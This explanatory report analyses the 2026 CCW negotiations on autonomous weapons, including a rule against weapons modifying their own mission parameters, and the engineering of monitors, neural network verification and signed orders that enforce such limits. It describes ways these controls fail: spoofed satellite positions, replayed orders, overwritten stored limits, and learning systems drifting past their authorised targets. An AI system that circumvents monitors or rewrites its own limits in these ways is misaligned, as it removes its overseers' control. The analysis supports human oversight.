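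China and Israel objected to the clause. China feared that it would in effect require constant human control and prevent people from giving a weapon reliable authority in advance. Israel argued that a weapon may lawfully update itself with nobody involved at the time, within legal and technical limits that people have already set. It proposed prohibiting only modifications made "in a way that would violate IHL".

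Both objections would be strong against a rule that required a person to approve every change during the flight. In air defence, as Singapore pointed out, threats may arrive within seconds. But the words "or authorized" seem to allow approval beforehand, which is most of what Israel wanted. Israel's replacement would also make the clause almost redundant, since attacks that violate IHL are already illegal. It would be far harder to apply, too, because engineers can design software that blocks any change without a valid authorisation, but no current weapon can assess whether a change would make a later attack disproportionate.

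Advance approval creates a different problem, because a broad enough approval makes the rule meaningless. Suppose the operator allows the munition to extend its search by up to 2 km to the east if it finds nothing in the original square. The possible search area grows from 100 to 120 square kilometres, and the operator can survey all of it before launch. If the operator instead allows the munition to follow enemy armour wherever it goes, they have still authorised every later change of area, but they have no idea what the munition will fly over. A reasonable way to distinguish the two cases is to treat every change allowed in advance as if it had already happened, and require the operator to judge the widest area, longest time and fullest list of targets that the weapon could reach. This is consistent with the ICRC's position on IHL, under which the user must account for every strike that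 could follow activation.

It also matters who gives the approval, because "a human" could be the officer who launches the munition or a programmer who wrote an update rule four years earlier and knew nothing about the battle. Bangladesh and Nigeria worried more generally that "direct or indirect" control would become nominal, and a programmer's old approval is a very indirect form of control.

The clause also treats tightening a limit like loosening one, a flaw that none of these objections addresses. A munition that detected ambulances in one corner of its square and stopped searching there would be modifying its geographical scope. Forbidding that would be perverse, and Finland noted during the same debate that a weapon's own software can abort an attack when it is too late for a person to do so. However, an exception for all tighter limits could make an attack on a civilian vehicle more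 likely. In the example with 10 armoured vehicles and 200 civilian ones, the chance of attacking a civilian vehicle was about 30%. If the munition gave up half of its square, and the remaining half held only 2 of the armoured vehicles and 100 of the civilian ones, the chance would rise to 2 / (2 + 1.9), or about 51%. An exception that only let the weapon break off an attack or end its mission early would avoid this, because a munition that has stopped searching for targets cannot select the wrong vehicle.

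### The rule applied to five cases

Suppose first that the munition encounters jamming at the northern edge of its square and replans its route to search the south. It has broken no rule, because its target type, area, time limit and number of engagements haven't changed. The new route may well change which vehicle it attacks, but the operator had to consider the whole square anyway.

Türkiye stated a similar understanding a few hours before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the clause does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation raises little difficulty as long as the weapon stays inside its area. Self-protection can be harder, because a drone can protect itself either by turning away from the radar tracking it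 or by destroying that radar. Destroying the radar would add a new type of target unless the operator had included radars from the start.

A reusable armed drone may keep learning while in service. Suppose its order still specifies armoured vehicles, but its rate of false matches drifts from 2% to 4% over several missions. Over the same 10 armoured and 200 civilian vehicles, the chance that it attacks a civilian one rises from 30% to about 46%. The better view is that the drone has changed its target type in practice, even though the name for it is the same. On a literal reading no mission parameter has changed, because every entry in the order is the same, but that reading would leave the rule's reference to machine learning with no purpose.

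The timing of the learning could matter too. The December text mentions only learning in "real time", which might exclude a drone that retrains itself in its hangar overnight. An intermediate draft limited the clause to weapons "while active in an operational context", which would have excluded overnight retraining even more clearly. The chair's suggestions dropped that phrase, and Denmark welcomed the deletion. If an officer approves each overnight update, the drone complies with every version of the rule, but the approval is worth little unless somebody has tested the new software first.

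Whether the rule permits an update to a target list can depend on what counts as part of "the system". If an intelligence officer adds a newly discovered enemy radar to the libraries of Harpy-like munitions already in the air, the rule permits it because a person made the change. If a headquarters computer adds the radar automatically after analysing intercepted signals, the answer depends on whether that computer belongs to the weapon system. The December text describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, which is broad enough to include a headquarters computer that feeds the munitions directly. A state that wanted to avoid the rule could call the computer a separate intelligence system, and nothing in the clause would settle the dispute. Read literally, the September wording would let any human change the list, including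 an enemy hacker. Requiring authorisation by someone in the responsible chain of command would prevent this.

Whether a swarm breaks the proposed rule depends on how the commander wrote the order. Suppose ten munitions each receive one sector, and when the enemy shoots down the munition in sector 4, its neighbour moves across to search there. The neighbour has changed its geographical scope without approval if the order assigned each munition its own sector, but not if it assigned the whole area to the group. The munitions behave the same way in both cases, so a commander can make the swarm comply by writing a looser order. That is tolerable only if the commander has assessed each sector as a place where any of the munitions might strike.

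The number of engagements raises the same question. A limit of two attacks per drone and a limit of twenty shared by ten drones allow the same total, but only the shared limit lets surviving drones use the attacks that lost drones never made. The chair's suggestions had removed the number of engagements from the list of limits, which pleased Denmark and displeased Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC. Norway seems right to argue that limiting how many attacks a weapon may make before someone reauthorises it is a practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended.

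A swarm may also fall outside the rules altogether. On the last day, the chair recorded an understanding that weapons used against a "specific group of targets" are excluded when the attacking personnel have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. If an officer has already found eight tanks, munitions that only divide those tanks among themselves might therefore not count as autonomous weapons, regardless of how much freedom they have in doing so. The exclusion does not apply if the officer only names a category, such as tanks, and the software decides which objects to attack.

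In the last case, a munition with fixed software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle and destroys it within its assigned square and hour. The operator did not want this, but no version of the clause prohibits it, because the munition has modified nothing. Such a munition satisfies paragraph 7C almost by default and can still have a 30% chance of hitting the wrong vehicle.

### The fight over "predictable" and "reliable"

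The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes paragraph 39 of the July draft as requiring a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and as also containing requirements of traceability and explainability. The ICRC considered these requirements essential to making human control meaningful. It read them together with paragraph 32, which prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

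"Reliable" was arguably the more important word, because a munition known to hit a civilian vehicle in three launches out of ten is predictable but not reliable. "Predictable" would have mattered more for a weapon whose error rate nobody had measured, or one that kept learning after its tests.

Acheson reports that at the January consultation some participants complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the December text. The language was back by July, and on 1 September Human Rights Watch urged states to keep it in a statement delivered at the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). By then the chair's suggestions had dropped the qualifier "adequately", which made the requirement look stricter and easier to object to.

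In the debate of 2 September, Ukraine's delegate defended the paragraph as common sense, since anyone responsible for using such a weapon must want it to be reliable and predictable. Ukraine's support carries some weight because the country is at war and has good reason to resist rules that would leave it with worse weapons. Mexico saw the terms as a foundation for human control and accountability, and Peru called them key to complying with IHL.

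Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom were willing to keep the requirement but wanted to qualify it. Australia's delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have separate technical meanings, and that a weapon needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard of predictability the paragraph required. The British delegate added that none of the three terms has a distinct legal meaning. Her delegation proposed "sufficiently predictable" and would have preferred to treat traceability as part of explainability, since both concern reconstructing how a system reached its output.

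The chair tried to meet these concerns in the revised draft of 3 September. He acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the terms as agreed IHL language or share an interpretation of them, and added an explanation of what the terms required in this context. He also replaced the requirement that people understand the weapon with a requirement that it can be understood, reasoning that nobody can guarantee understanding. That afternoon, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Peru still counted reliability, predictability and traceability among the text's achievements, while Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing.

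The final version came two days later. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it removes the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes, but does not attribute each deletion to a particular government. Austria later complained at a preparatory meeting for the November conference that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript.

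The two governments' broader reasons are clearer. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington wanted flexibility in the text, including on human judgement. Varella's *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026) recounts that in March the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care". Russia told the preparatory meeting that international law already applies fully to these weapons, that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control.

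The best argument for the deletion is that states would only dispute so vague a standard, which is also the argument against banning "unpredictable" weapons by name. Singapore made a related point on 1 September, saying that the test under IHL is what an attacker could anticipate, not perfect prediction. But Singapore concluded that the text should use careful qualifiers, which seems a better inference than deletion. The law of war already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which got what precision they have from military manuals and court judgments. "Adequately reliable" could have developed in the same way, and it would have given states a reason to agree on the common metrics that UNIDIR's 2020 study found lacking.

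The deletion mattered less than one might think from the reaction to it, because the July paragraph contained no error rate, no confidence level and no way of checking either. A government could have promised "adequate" reliability in Geneva without changing the munition it fielded.

### What survived in the adopted report

The group was due to finish on Friday 4 September. The text was still unsettled that afternoon, so the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline, and called delegates back for 7:30 p.m. They adopted the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, in the early hours of Saturday.

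The rule against self-modification was probably kept. When Türkiye recorded its understanding that afternoon, it referred to the clause as paragraph 36(d), one number lower than in the previous day's draft, and Human Rights Watch does not list the clause among the provisions that were lost. Türkiye's statement is good evidence that the rule was still in the text a few hours before the end, but it does little to establish the final wording because Türkiye did not quote the rule.

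It is also unclear how firmly the report states the rule. The December text used "should". On 1 September the ICRC and Egypt wanted every measure in the list to be required, while Israel and Canada wanted states to choose among the measures according to the circumstances. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped to produce agreement, but it allows a state to accept the list and later explain that the measure on self-modification did not suit a particular weapon. The report is in any case non-binding, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations.

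Another late change in wording also bears on the rule. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control", and the adopted text refers to "control and human judgement". Israel supported the reversal because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon throughout its operation. Pakistan objected that separating "human" from "control" invites the reading that a machine could control itself. The United Kingdom supported the new order for a more practical reason, which was that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a weapon needs. An automatic timer is a good control, and often better than a tired operator. But Pakistan's concern is fair if the same software both sets and enforces the limit, and the clause on mission parameters is the part of the text that most directly prevents this.

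The report replaces predictability and reliability with a weaker requirement. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". A manufacturer could meet this requirement by supplying an accurate manual, even if no operator had read it. The requirement also doesn't address the tractor example, since a commander may understand very well that a munition makes the wrong choice 30% of the time.

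### The Pentagon's own version

The American position in Geneva is in tension with American policy at home. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that changes, including through machine learning, must be tested again to confirm that its safety features still work and that it still operates as intended.

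This is broader than paragraph 7C in one respect. Paragraph 7C does not cover the munition with the slow clock, but the directive requires that munition to stop because by minute 61 it is acting outside the time its operator intended. The directive's standard of "acceptable levels" of unintended engagements also loosely covers the tractor. The directive also requires technology that personnel can audit and explain, which is close to the traceability and explainability dropped from the Geneva report.

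The directive is more permissive in another respect, because it does not forbid a weapon to change its own decision functions and relies on new tests to catch any harm. That works for an update installed between missions. But if a drone altered its classifier between two attacks, applying the directive strictly would mean grounding it for retesting after every change. In practice the two approaches depend on each other. Software can compare its actions only with limits that someone has entered, not with an intention in a commander's mind, and retesting after known changes is of little use if the weapon can also make changes that no one knows about.

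The United States can support these rules for its own forces and oppose them in a treaty without contradicting itself. A national directive lets the Pentagon decide what "acceptable" means without exposing that decision to rivals who might not comply. The weakness for everyone else is that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive whenever it likes. It ordered a rewrite in June 2026, and the new version need not keep the provisions on operator intentions or retesting.

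### Two more years of drafting

The September report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. The CCW decides by consensus, so majority support is not enough.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Anews reports that states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. This goes further than the group's previous mandate, which only let it formulate elements of a possible instrument. It still falls well short of the binding treaty that the UN Secretary-General wanted concluded by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said such a treaty was still possible. The ICRC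 regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

The new group can discuss how to define "mission parameter" and "material", and whose authorisation counts. Agreement on each of these seems possible, since even Israel and China objected more to the clause's wording than to its purpose. Restoring the word "reliable" will be harder, because the states that would not accept it in a non-binding report have even less reason to accept it in a treaty.

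## Building limits that the weapon cannot override

Even if every state accepted the rule against self-modification, engineers would still have to build weapons that obey it. It is very hard to show that a large learned controller will always stay inside its assigned area, because testers cannot try every situation and the controller may contain no readable rule about areas. Engineers can instead leave that controller unproven and place a much simpler device between it and the weapon's fins and warhead, which is called run-time assurance. This approach can enforce limits on place, time and number of attacks quite strictly, but it is much less able to enforce a limit on what the weapon may hit.

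### How a simple monitor limits a complex controller

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common design with four parts: a complex controller that flies the aircraft, a monitor that detects an approaching violation of a limit, a simple backup controller, and a rule for switching between the two controllers. In a loitering munition, the complex controller might be a neural network that steers the search, and the backup might be a hard turn away from the boundary followed by circling.

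These parts repeat the same steps many times a second. The complex controller proposes a command, such as "continue east". The monitor calculates where that command would put the munition a moment later, and whether the backup could still keep it inside its area from there. If it could, the switching rule lets the command through unchanged; otherwise, the backup takes over. The munition therefore moves only to places from which the backup can keep it inside its area, so there is always room to turn when the monitor rejects a command.

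The monitor would have to check that the munition can still stay inside its area, not just that it is inside now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it.

This design is attractive because its guarantee does not depend on the complex controller. Engineers have to verify only the other three parts, and they do not have to repeat that work when the complex controller changes. A reusable drone could learn from every mission and still be unable to leave its area, as long as the learning could not alter the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

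Switching to a backup is abrupt, because the munition flies normally until the last moment and then turns as hard as it can. A smoother design narrows the choice of commands as the limit gets closer. Engineers define a function *h*(*x*) of the munition's state *x*, which includes its position, speed and heading. The states where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 form the safe set, from which the munition can still keep within its limit. The monitor then permits only commands that satisfy the barrier condition

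d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*),

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is a function that equals zero when *h* is zero and rises as *h* rises. In words, the munition may use up its safety margin, but only at a rate that shrinks as the margin shrinks. Once the margin is zero, it may not use up any more, so *h* never becomes negative. Among the permitted commands, the software picks the one closest to what the complex controller proposed.

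The condition is useless if the munition reaches a state in which no available command satisfies it. Hobbs and colleagues say the key challenge of the method is finding a large safe set that contains no such states.

### Keeping a munition inside its area

A boundary on a map is one of the easier limits to enforce, and the calculation needs only school physics. An aircraft in a level turn follows a circle of radius

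*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *φ*),

where *v* is its speed, *φ* its bank angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 50 m/s with a 45° bank, the radius is 2,500 / 9.81, or about 255 m. A munition flying straight at the boundary travels one full radius towards it before the turn brings it parallel. If the system takes half a second to react, the munition covers another 25 m. Assuming that its position estimate may be wrong by 30 m, the monitor must act about

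255 + 25 + 30 = 310 m

before the boundary.

A munition that approaches at an angle needs less room. Let *d* be its distance from the boundary and *ψ* the angle between its course and the shortest line to the boundary, so that *ψ* is zero when it flies straight at the boundary and 90° when it flies parallel. Turning away then takes it only *r*(1 − sin *ψ*) closer, and a suitable safety function is

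*h* = *d* − *r*(1 − sin *ψ*) − 55,

where the 55 m covers the delay and the navigation error. On a course straight at the boundary, *h* is simply *d* − 310, and it falls by 50 m every second. Suppose engineers choose *α*(*h*) = *h*/2 per second. The barrier condition then permits straight flight as long as *h* is at least 100 m, which means until the munition is 410 m from the boundary. If it were still flying straight at the boundary 360 m away, it would have to turn at half its maximum rate or more, and at 310 m it would have to turn as hard as it could. A turn at the maximum rate stops *h* from falling at all, so the munition always has at least one permitted command.

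The distance needed also depends on the choice of backup. Hobbs and colleagues work through a similar problem in which the only backup is a turn in one fixed direction. By their formula, a munition flying parallel to a boundary on its left would need two radii, or 510 m, if its backup always turned left, because it would first have to circle towards the boundary. A backup that can turn either way avoids this.

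Wind can make the figure of 310 m dangerously low. A 10 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary carries the munition along throughout the turn and increases the distance needed to about 400 m. Speed has an even larger effect because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. At 100 m/s, the monitor would have to act about 1.1 km before the boundary, even in still air. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model of the aircraft becomes invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model, so the calculation has to include wind from the start.

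A cautious monitor also reduces the area that the munition can search. A monitor that kept the munition 310 m inside every edge would reduce the searchable area of a square 10 km on each side from 100 to 88 square kilometres. In a square 1 km on each side, it would leave an inner square only 380 m across, too small for the munition's turning circle. Commanders who want small areas therefore need slower or more agile weapons, or a monitor that takes the munition's course into account.

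A time limit works similarly. If a dive lasts 8 seconds and the munition must not attack after 60 minutes, the monitor must block any dive that would start after 59 minutes and 52 seconds. The backup must also do something acceptable when the time runs out, such as disarming the warhead and landing in a field checked beforehand.

Limits can also conflict with one another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geographic boundary at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers and the software deals with the more urgent one first, the aircraft may avoid the ground by climbing across the boundary. That is the right priority when a pilot is on board, but if the aircraft is an uncrewed munition and there is a village beyond the boundary, it would usually be better to let it hit the ground.

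### When the position is false

In these formulas, *d* is the munition's estimate of its distance from the boundary. If an enemy can change that estimate, the monitor enforces the boundary in the wrong place.

Suppose an enemy transmitter imitates navigation satellites and shifts the munition's estimated position inwards by 2 m every second. After ten minutes the estimate is wrong by 1,200 m. If the munition flies towards the boundary, the monitor acts when the estimated distance to the boundary is 310 m, but the munition is already 890 m outside. The delay and the turn carry it another 280 m, so it ends up almost 1.2 km beyond its limit even though the monitor's calculations were all correct.

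Hobbs and colleagues recommend checks for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range. These would catch a position that suddenly jumped by a kilometre, but they would miss a drift of 2 m/s, which looks like the effect of a light wind. A better check compares the satellite position with an independent one. This could come from inertial sensors, which add up the munition's own accelerations, or from a camera whose pictures of the ground are matched to stored images. However, inertial sensors cheap enough for a munition also drift, and cloud may block the camera's view, so the assumed error of 30 m may have to increase during the flight.

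When the weapon's position sources disagree, the safest response is to stop attacking and end the mission. This gives the enemy an easy way to defeat the weapon by disrupting its navigation. An army that lost half its munitions this way would be under heavy pressure to relax the check. A commander who wanted to know how firm the area limit was would need to ask what the weapon does without a reliable position.

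### Evidence from the F-16 and the X-62A

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance with a human as the complex controller. Its monitor continually predicts the path a pull-up manoeuvre would take, and starts the manoeuvre when that path, with a buffer, would touch the terrain.

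The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so one count may be newer. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, and both counts of pilots saved already exceed the forecast for people.

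These numbers are strong evidence that a simple monitor can work for years on real aircraft. They are not a success rate, because they leave out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying an intact aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024) also reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

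A weapon would need to reverse two features that made Auto GCAS acceptable to pilots. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, so the pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. To avoid unnecessary pull-ups, the designers measured when pilots would pull up and made the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. In a munition, the complex controller takes the pilot's place, and it must not be able to switch the system off.

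Auto GCAS relies on satellite navigation and a digital terrain map, according to another page from the Air Force Research Laboratory. It stays inactive when one of its supporting systems has failed, which is sensible because a pilot can still fly the aircraft. A munition has no pilot, so its monitor should block attacks when its sensors fail.

Learned controllers have flown a real fighter too, though for a much shorter time. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft and test new control software. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023) reports that AI software flew it several times in December 2022 in a research programme run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The programme manager told DefenseScoop that there were no major problems but some results differed from the simulations. The flights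 used simulated opponents and weapons.

In later flights, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DefenseScoop reports that in a further experiment the X-62A made 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor.

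Edwards Air Force Base says the dogfights proved that aviation can use such AI safely. They showed that it is possible, but even if the software had stayed the same throughout, 21 flights without an accident would rule out only accident rates above about 13% per flight. A team that changes thousands of lines of code between flights cannot build a long test record for any one version, so it needs protection that does not depend on the version. Safety pilots on board supplied some of that protection, but a munition would not have them.

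### Limits that a monitor can measure

A monitor enforces a limit by comparing a measurement with a number, so its guarantee is only as good as the measurement.

| Limit | What the monitor needs to measure | How the measurement can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position | False satellite signals or drifting sensors |
| Duration | Elapsed time | A slow clock, or one that restarts |
| Number of attacks | Weapons released | A counter that resets when the power fails |
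| Target type | What the object is | A high score for an unfamiliar or disguised civilian vehicle |
| No civilians nearby | Whether people are present | People inside buildings or under trees |

The limits on area, duration and number of attacks use quantities that engineers can define exactly and measure with simple instruments. If a munition's clock ran slow and let it search past its 60-minute limit, a second clock would reveal the error. Hardware can also limit the number of attacks, since a munition with one warhead cannot make two attacks whatever its software does.

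The limits on target type and nearby civilians are different because no instrument measures "armoured vehicle" or "civilian", so the monitor relies on a classifier's score. Engineers can prove that the munition never dives unless the score exceeds 0.9, and the proof may take only a few lines. To prove that it never dives on a civilian vehicle, they would also have to prove that no civilian vehicle ever scores above 0.9. Nobody can even state that claim precisely, because no formula describes every image of every civilian vehicle.

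A proof therefore guarantees a limit on target type only to the extent that the classifier is accurate. The munition that had a 30% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle in mixed traffic would still have that chance even if a perfect monitor enforced its score threshold.

### What verifiers can prove about a neural network

Some researchers try to prove properties of the neural network itself. Their standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, about 13,000 adjustable numbers (parameters) and five inputs that describe the two aircraft. One property researchers try to prove is that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

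Each neuron in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Every neuron is therefore either on or off. In principle a verifier could check each combination of states separately, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

Modern verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, the verifier takes a range of inputs and calculates a value that the output cannot fall below. If that value is high enough, the property holds for every input in the range. If not, the verifier splits the range into smaller ones and tries again, working on tens of thousands of ranges at once.

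A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Suppose its output is

*s* = 1.5 − max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*),

and engineers want to prove that *s* is positive whenever *x* is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output can be as high as 1, so a first bound gives *s* ≥ 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing. If the verifier splits the range at zero, only one neuron can be on in each half. The bound is then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in both halves, and the proof is complete. It covers infinitely many values of *x*, which no number of tests could do.

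Reluplex, a verifier published in 2017, made ACAS Xu a standard test. Checking the original properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* on a contest with 186 ACAS Xu questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each.

The same contest posed questions about much larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but verifiers did not necessarily answer them. In the main part of the contest, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reported an addition to α,β-CROWN that let it prove more properties of image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural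 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists transformers, the type of network behind language models, among those that the program supports. However, the vision transformers in the 2025 contest had fewer than 80,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

Size is therefore a weaker objection to verification than it was in 2017. A more serious problem is that the proofs about large networks cover very little. Most of them start from one image and show that small changes to it would not alter the network's answer. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by at most 1 part in 255. Another set of verification problems involved a camera that moved by a hundredth of a millimetre. Even if a verifier proved such a property for 10,000 photographs of tractors, the classifier could still mistake a tractor in a new photograph for a tank.

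Proofs that cover every state a system can be in exist mainly for very small networks. The 2025 contest included a set of questions about proving safety in this way for control tasks. The tasks involved two to six measured quantities, and the networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A simple flight monitor is about that size, but an object detector is far larger. For the contest's detection questions, the researchers shrank a well-known detector and gave it images only 52 pixels across.

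One way to widen the proofs is to add a second network that generates images from a few numbers, such as the distance to a vehicle and some settings for the surroundings. A verifier can then cover every combination of those numbers. Kaulen and colleagues describe verification problems of this kind for road scenes and for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway by camera. But the proof covers only images the second network can generate. If it never generates a tractor under camouflage netting, the verifier never checks one, and a munition's operator has the same problem as with an inaccurate simulator.

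A proof about a network alone may also not cover what happens when the network steers something. A munition could leave its area through a long series of small turns that each looked harmless. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate contest for this problem, in which verifiers must analyse the network together with the motion of the vehicle it controls.

Verifiers are programs and sometimes make mistakes. Under the strictest scoring, the organisers of the 2025 contest counted five wrong or unsupported answers from the second-placed program and two from the fourth. They also found that the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A network proved to satisfy a property on a laboratory computer might therefore narrowly violate it on the chip inside a munition. The organisers would eventually like every verifier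 to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which seems a reasonable minimum for a weapon.

### Whether undecidability rules out proof

A more radical objection is that verifying such weapons is mathematically impossible. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) derives a version of this objection from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever.

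Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, in every case, whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that used the predictor on its own behaviour and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

Englert and colleagues imagine an engineer with a criminal past who delivers software for a railway switch. A robot has her complete source code and must detain her if any input would make the software send a train into a group of workers, and release her otherwise. They prove that no algorithm can always make the right choice, even if the switch software always finishes quickly.

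The proof reduces the halting problem to a question about the switch. For any program *B*, one can write switch software that runs *B* for as many steps as there are characters in the software's input. If *B* stops within that many steps, the software sends the train towards the workers; otherwise it does nothing. Some input will therefore cause a disaster if and only if *B* eventually stops. A robot that could determine, for any switch software, whether some input would cause a disaster could then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

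The theorem correctly rules out a machine that can judge all software, but it is a much weaker argument against verifying a particular weapon. It applies to methods that must work for every possible program. Designers need to prove something about only one program, and they can choose one that is easy to check.

Such a program might read a fixed number of measurements, perform a fixed number of steps and use a fixed amount of memory. The construction with *B* no longer works, because it needs inputs of unlimited length. The monitor for the 310 m boundary fits this restricted form, and so does a neural network of fixed size. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT can always reach an answer about networks like those of ACAS Xu if it has enough time. That may take too long to be practical, even though it is logically possible.

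The robot in the story also faces a stricter demand than a weapons inspector. It must never detain an innocent engineer, so it cannot reject all software that it does not understand. An inspector can refuse every weapon that comes without proof that it is safe. This will exclude some safe designs, which wastes money and sacrifices capability but does not take away an innocent person's freedom.

Englert and colleagues accept much of this. They concede that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial, and they recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software and a machine-checkable proof. They still think it is best never to develop such weapons. They also fear that a government could cite their theorem to excuse an unlawful killing as mathematically unavoidable. That excuse fails if designers can choose checkable software, because the government chose software that nobody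 could check.

The theorem matters more for a weapon that rewrites its own software. A built-in checker could not correctly judge every possible new version, so it would have to reject some harmless ones or accept some dangerous ones. The safe choice is to reject any version that comes without a proof of safety. A weapon with that rule would probably improve itself very slowly, so a designer might prefer to let the complex controller change and keep only the monitor fixed.

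### Protecting the stored limits

A monitor is no use if other software can change the numbers it enforces. The munition's boundary might be four pairs of coordinates in memory, and a single faulty instruction in the search program could overwrite one of them. So could an enemy who broke into the system, or a learning process with access to that part of memory.

Engineers can store the monitor's program in read-only memory, which the munition's processors can read but cannot electrically alter. The boundary and time limit are harder to protect this way because they differ for every mission, so someone has to write them shortly before launch. A switch that physically disconnects the writing circuit at launch would then fix them for the flight. However, the operator could not shrink the area later, even after learning that refugees had entered it. A designer could instead allow changes that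 end the mission early and block all others.

If operators need to send new limits during the flight, the munition must tell a real order from a false one. A digital signature makes this possible with two mathematically linked keys. Headquarters uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature from the exact text of the order. The munition checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered a single character. An enemy who captures a munition and reads the public key from its memory still cannot feasibly use it to sign a false order.

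Englert and colleagues propose that every AI system should have its own private key in tamper-resistant hardware, so that it can sign a record of what it did. That key is suitable for signing records, but if a munition also accepted orders signed with it, the munition could authorise its own changes. The private key for orders should therefore stay with people in the chain of command. Each order also needs a mission number and an expiry time, or an enemy could record yesterday's valid order for a larger area and send it again today.

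A signature shows that the order came from someone with the key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the person read the order or that the area contains no village. A signature on the software protects it only at the moment of the check. If the munition checks its program at launch and a fault changes the copy in working memory ten minutes later, the signature on the stored version remains valid.

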